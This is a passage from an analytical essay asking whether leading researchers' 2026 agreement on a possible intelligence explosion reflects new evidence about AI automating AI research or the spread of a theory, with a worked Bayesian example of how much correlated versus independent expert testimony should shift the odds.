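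The other explanation is that new evidence changed everybody's mind. For decades, Good's loop was speculation because no machine could do AI research. According to Anthropic figures that Stan reports, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Hinton's October post about leading researchers' recent change of mind, which 董 quotes, fits this explanation. People with no obvious reason to adopt a rationalist theory, such as Andrew Barto and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also co-wrote the paper. The signatures of OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark are harder to interpret, because both men can see evidence that outsiders can't but also work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

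The timing of each person's change of view can help distinguish these explanations. Someone persuaded by evidence from automated research should have changed their view after AI began doing a substantial amount of research, while someone persuaded by a theory could have changed it at any time after learning of the theory.

Bengio's view came too early for the 2026 data to explain it. He described a takeoff of months in July 2024, and Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research led by AI was still below 1 per cent in February 2026. In his talk of April 2025 he again mentioned a possible "rapid takeoff", which might leave one company or country far ahead of the others. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which Mindermann co-wrote, also dates Turing Award winners' warnings about autonomous AI research to 2024. Bengio may have taken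 the mechanism from other writers or worked it out himself.

Hinton's timing fits the new evidence better. He first discussed the explosion at length in autumn 2026, a few months after Anthropic's estimate began to rise steeply. But the timing would be the same if co-authors he had known since 2023 had invited him to sign a paper they were already writing. The date of a signature depends on when the paper is ready, so it is weak evidence of when each person changed their mind. An email or lecture from early 2025 in which Hinton gave his view of takeoff would be much better evidence.

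A survey could show whether other researchers changed their minds too. Suppose AI Impacts again asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. If researchers with no links to GovAI, Forethought or similar groups were much more convinced than in 2023, that would favour evidence as the explanation. If only people who work with those groups had changed their minds, the spread of a theory would be the more likely explanation. The survey would have to ask respondents whose work they had read, since a widely publicised paper can spread a theory to people who have never met its authors.

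People's reactions to evidence against the theory would also be informative. If AI did more and more of the research but progress didn't speed up, someone persuaded by the data should become less confident, while someone who mainly trusts the theory might say that the explosion had only been delayed.

CSET warns that people can look at the same figures and still disagree because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. Naam thinks a company that depends heavily on AI for its research may get no faster, while someone who expects high returns sees that dependence as the beginning of an explosion. Anthropic's figures can therefore change a person's forecast only if that person has a theory of what they mean. The most plausible account of the 2026 agreement is that the theory supplied the mechanism and the evidence made it seem close, though not to Naam.

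### How much a second witness adds

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI progress will become ten times as fast within two years of AI taking over AI research. A well-informed witness then says it will happen, and this testimony is strong enough to triple the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance.

If a second, equally reliable witness has reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, the odds triple again, reaching 9 to 9, or a probability of 50 per cent. The odds stay at 3 to 9 if the second witness is only repeating the first.

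Suppose the growth model that Davidson, Ho, Whitfill and others developed replaces the first witness, and Hinton replaces the second. If Hinton had estimated the speed of takeoff from his own research, his agreement would raise the chance from 25 to 50 per cent, but if he signed because he trusted their model, the chance should stay close to 25.

Hinton's signature might slightly raise the chance that the paper's analysis is correct, because he is an expert who could have refused to sign. Suppose that chance starts at 25 per cent, and that he would sign a correct analysis 60 per cent of the time and a mistaken one 40 per cent of the time. His signature would then multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the chance to about 33 per cent. The other authors' signatures also count as evidence, but each adds less if later signers relied on earlier ones. Treating all 22 authors as independent witnesses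 would multiply the odds by about 7,500, which is more than one paper can justify.

Even if new evidence persuaded everyone and nobody copied anybody else, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the people who now take an intelligence explosion seriously rely on the same few figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, so if those figures are wrong, they could all make the same mistake. Independent evidence about speed would need a different source, such as records from another company that an outsider had analysed with a different method.
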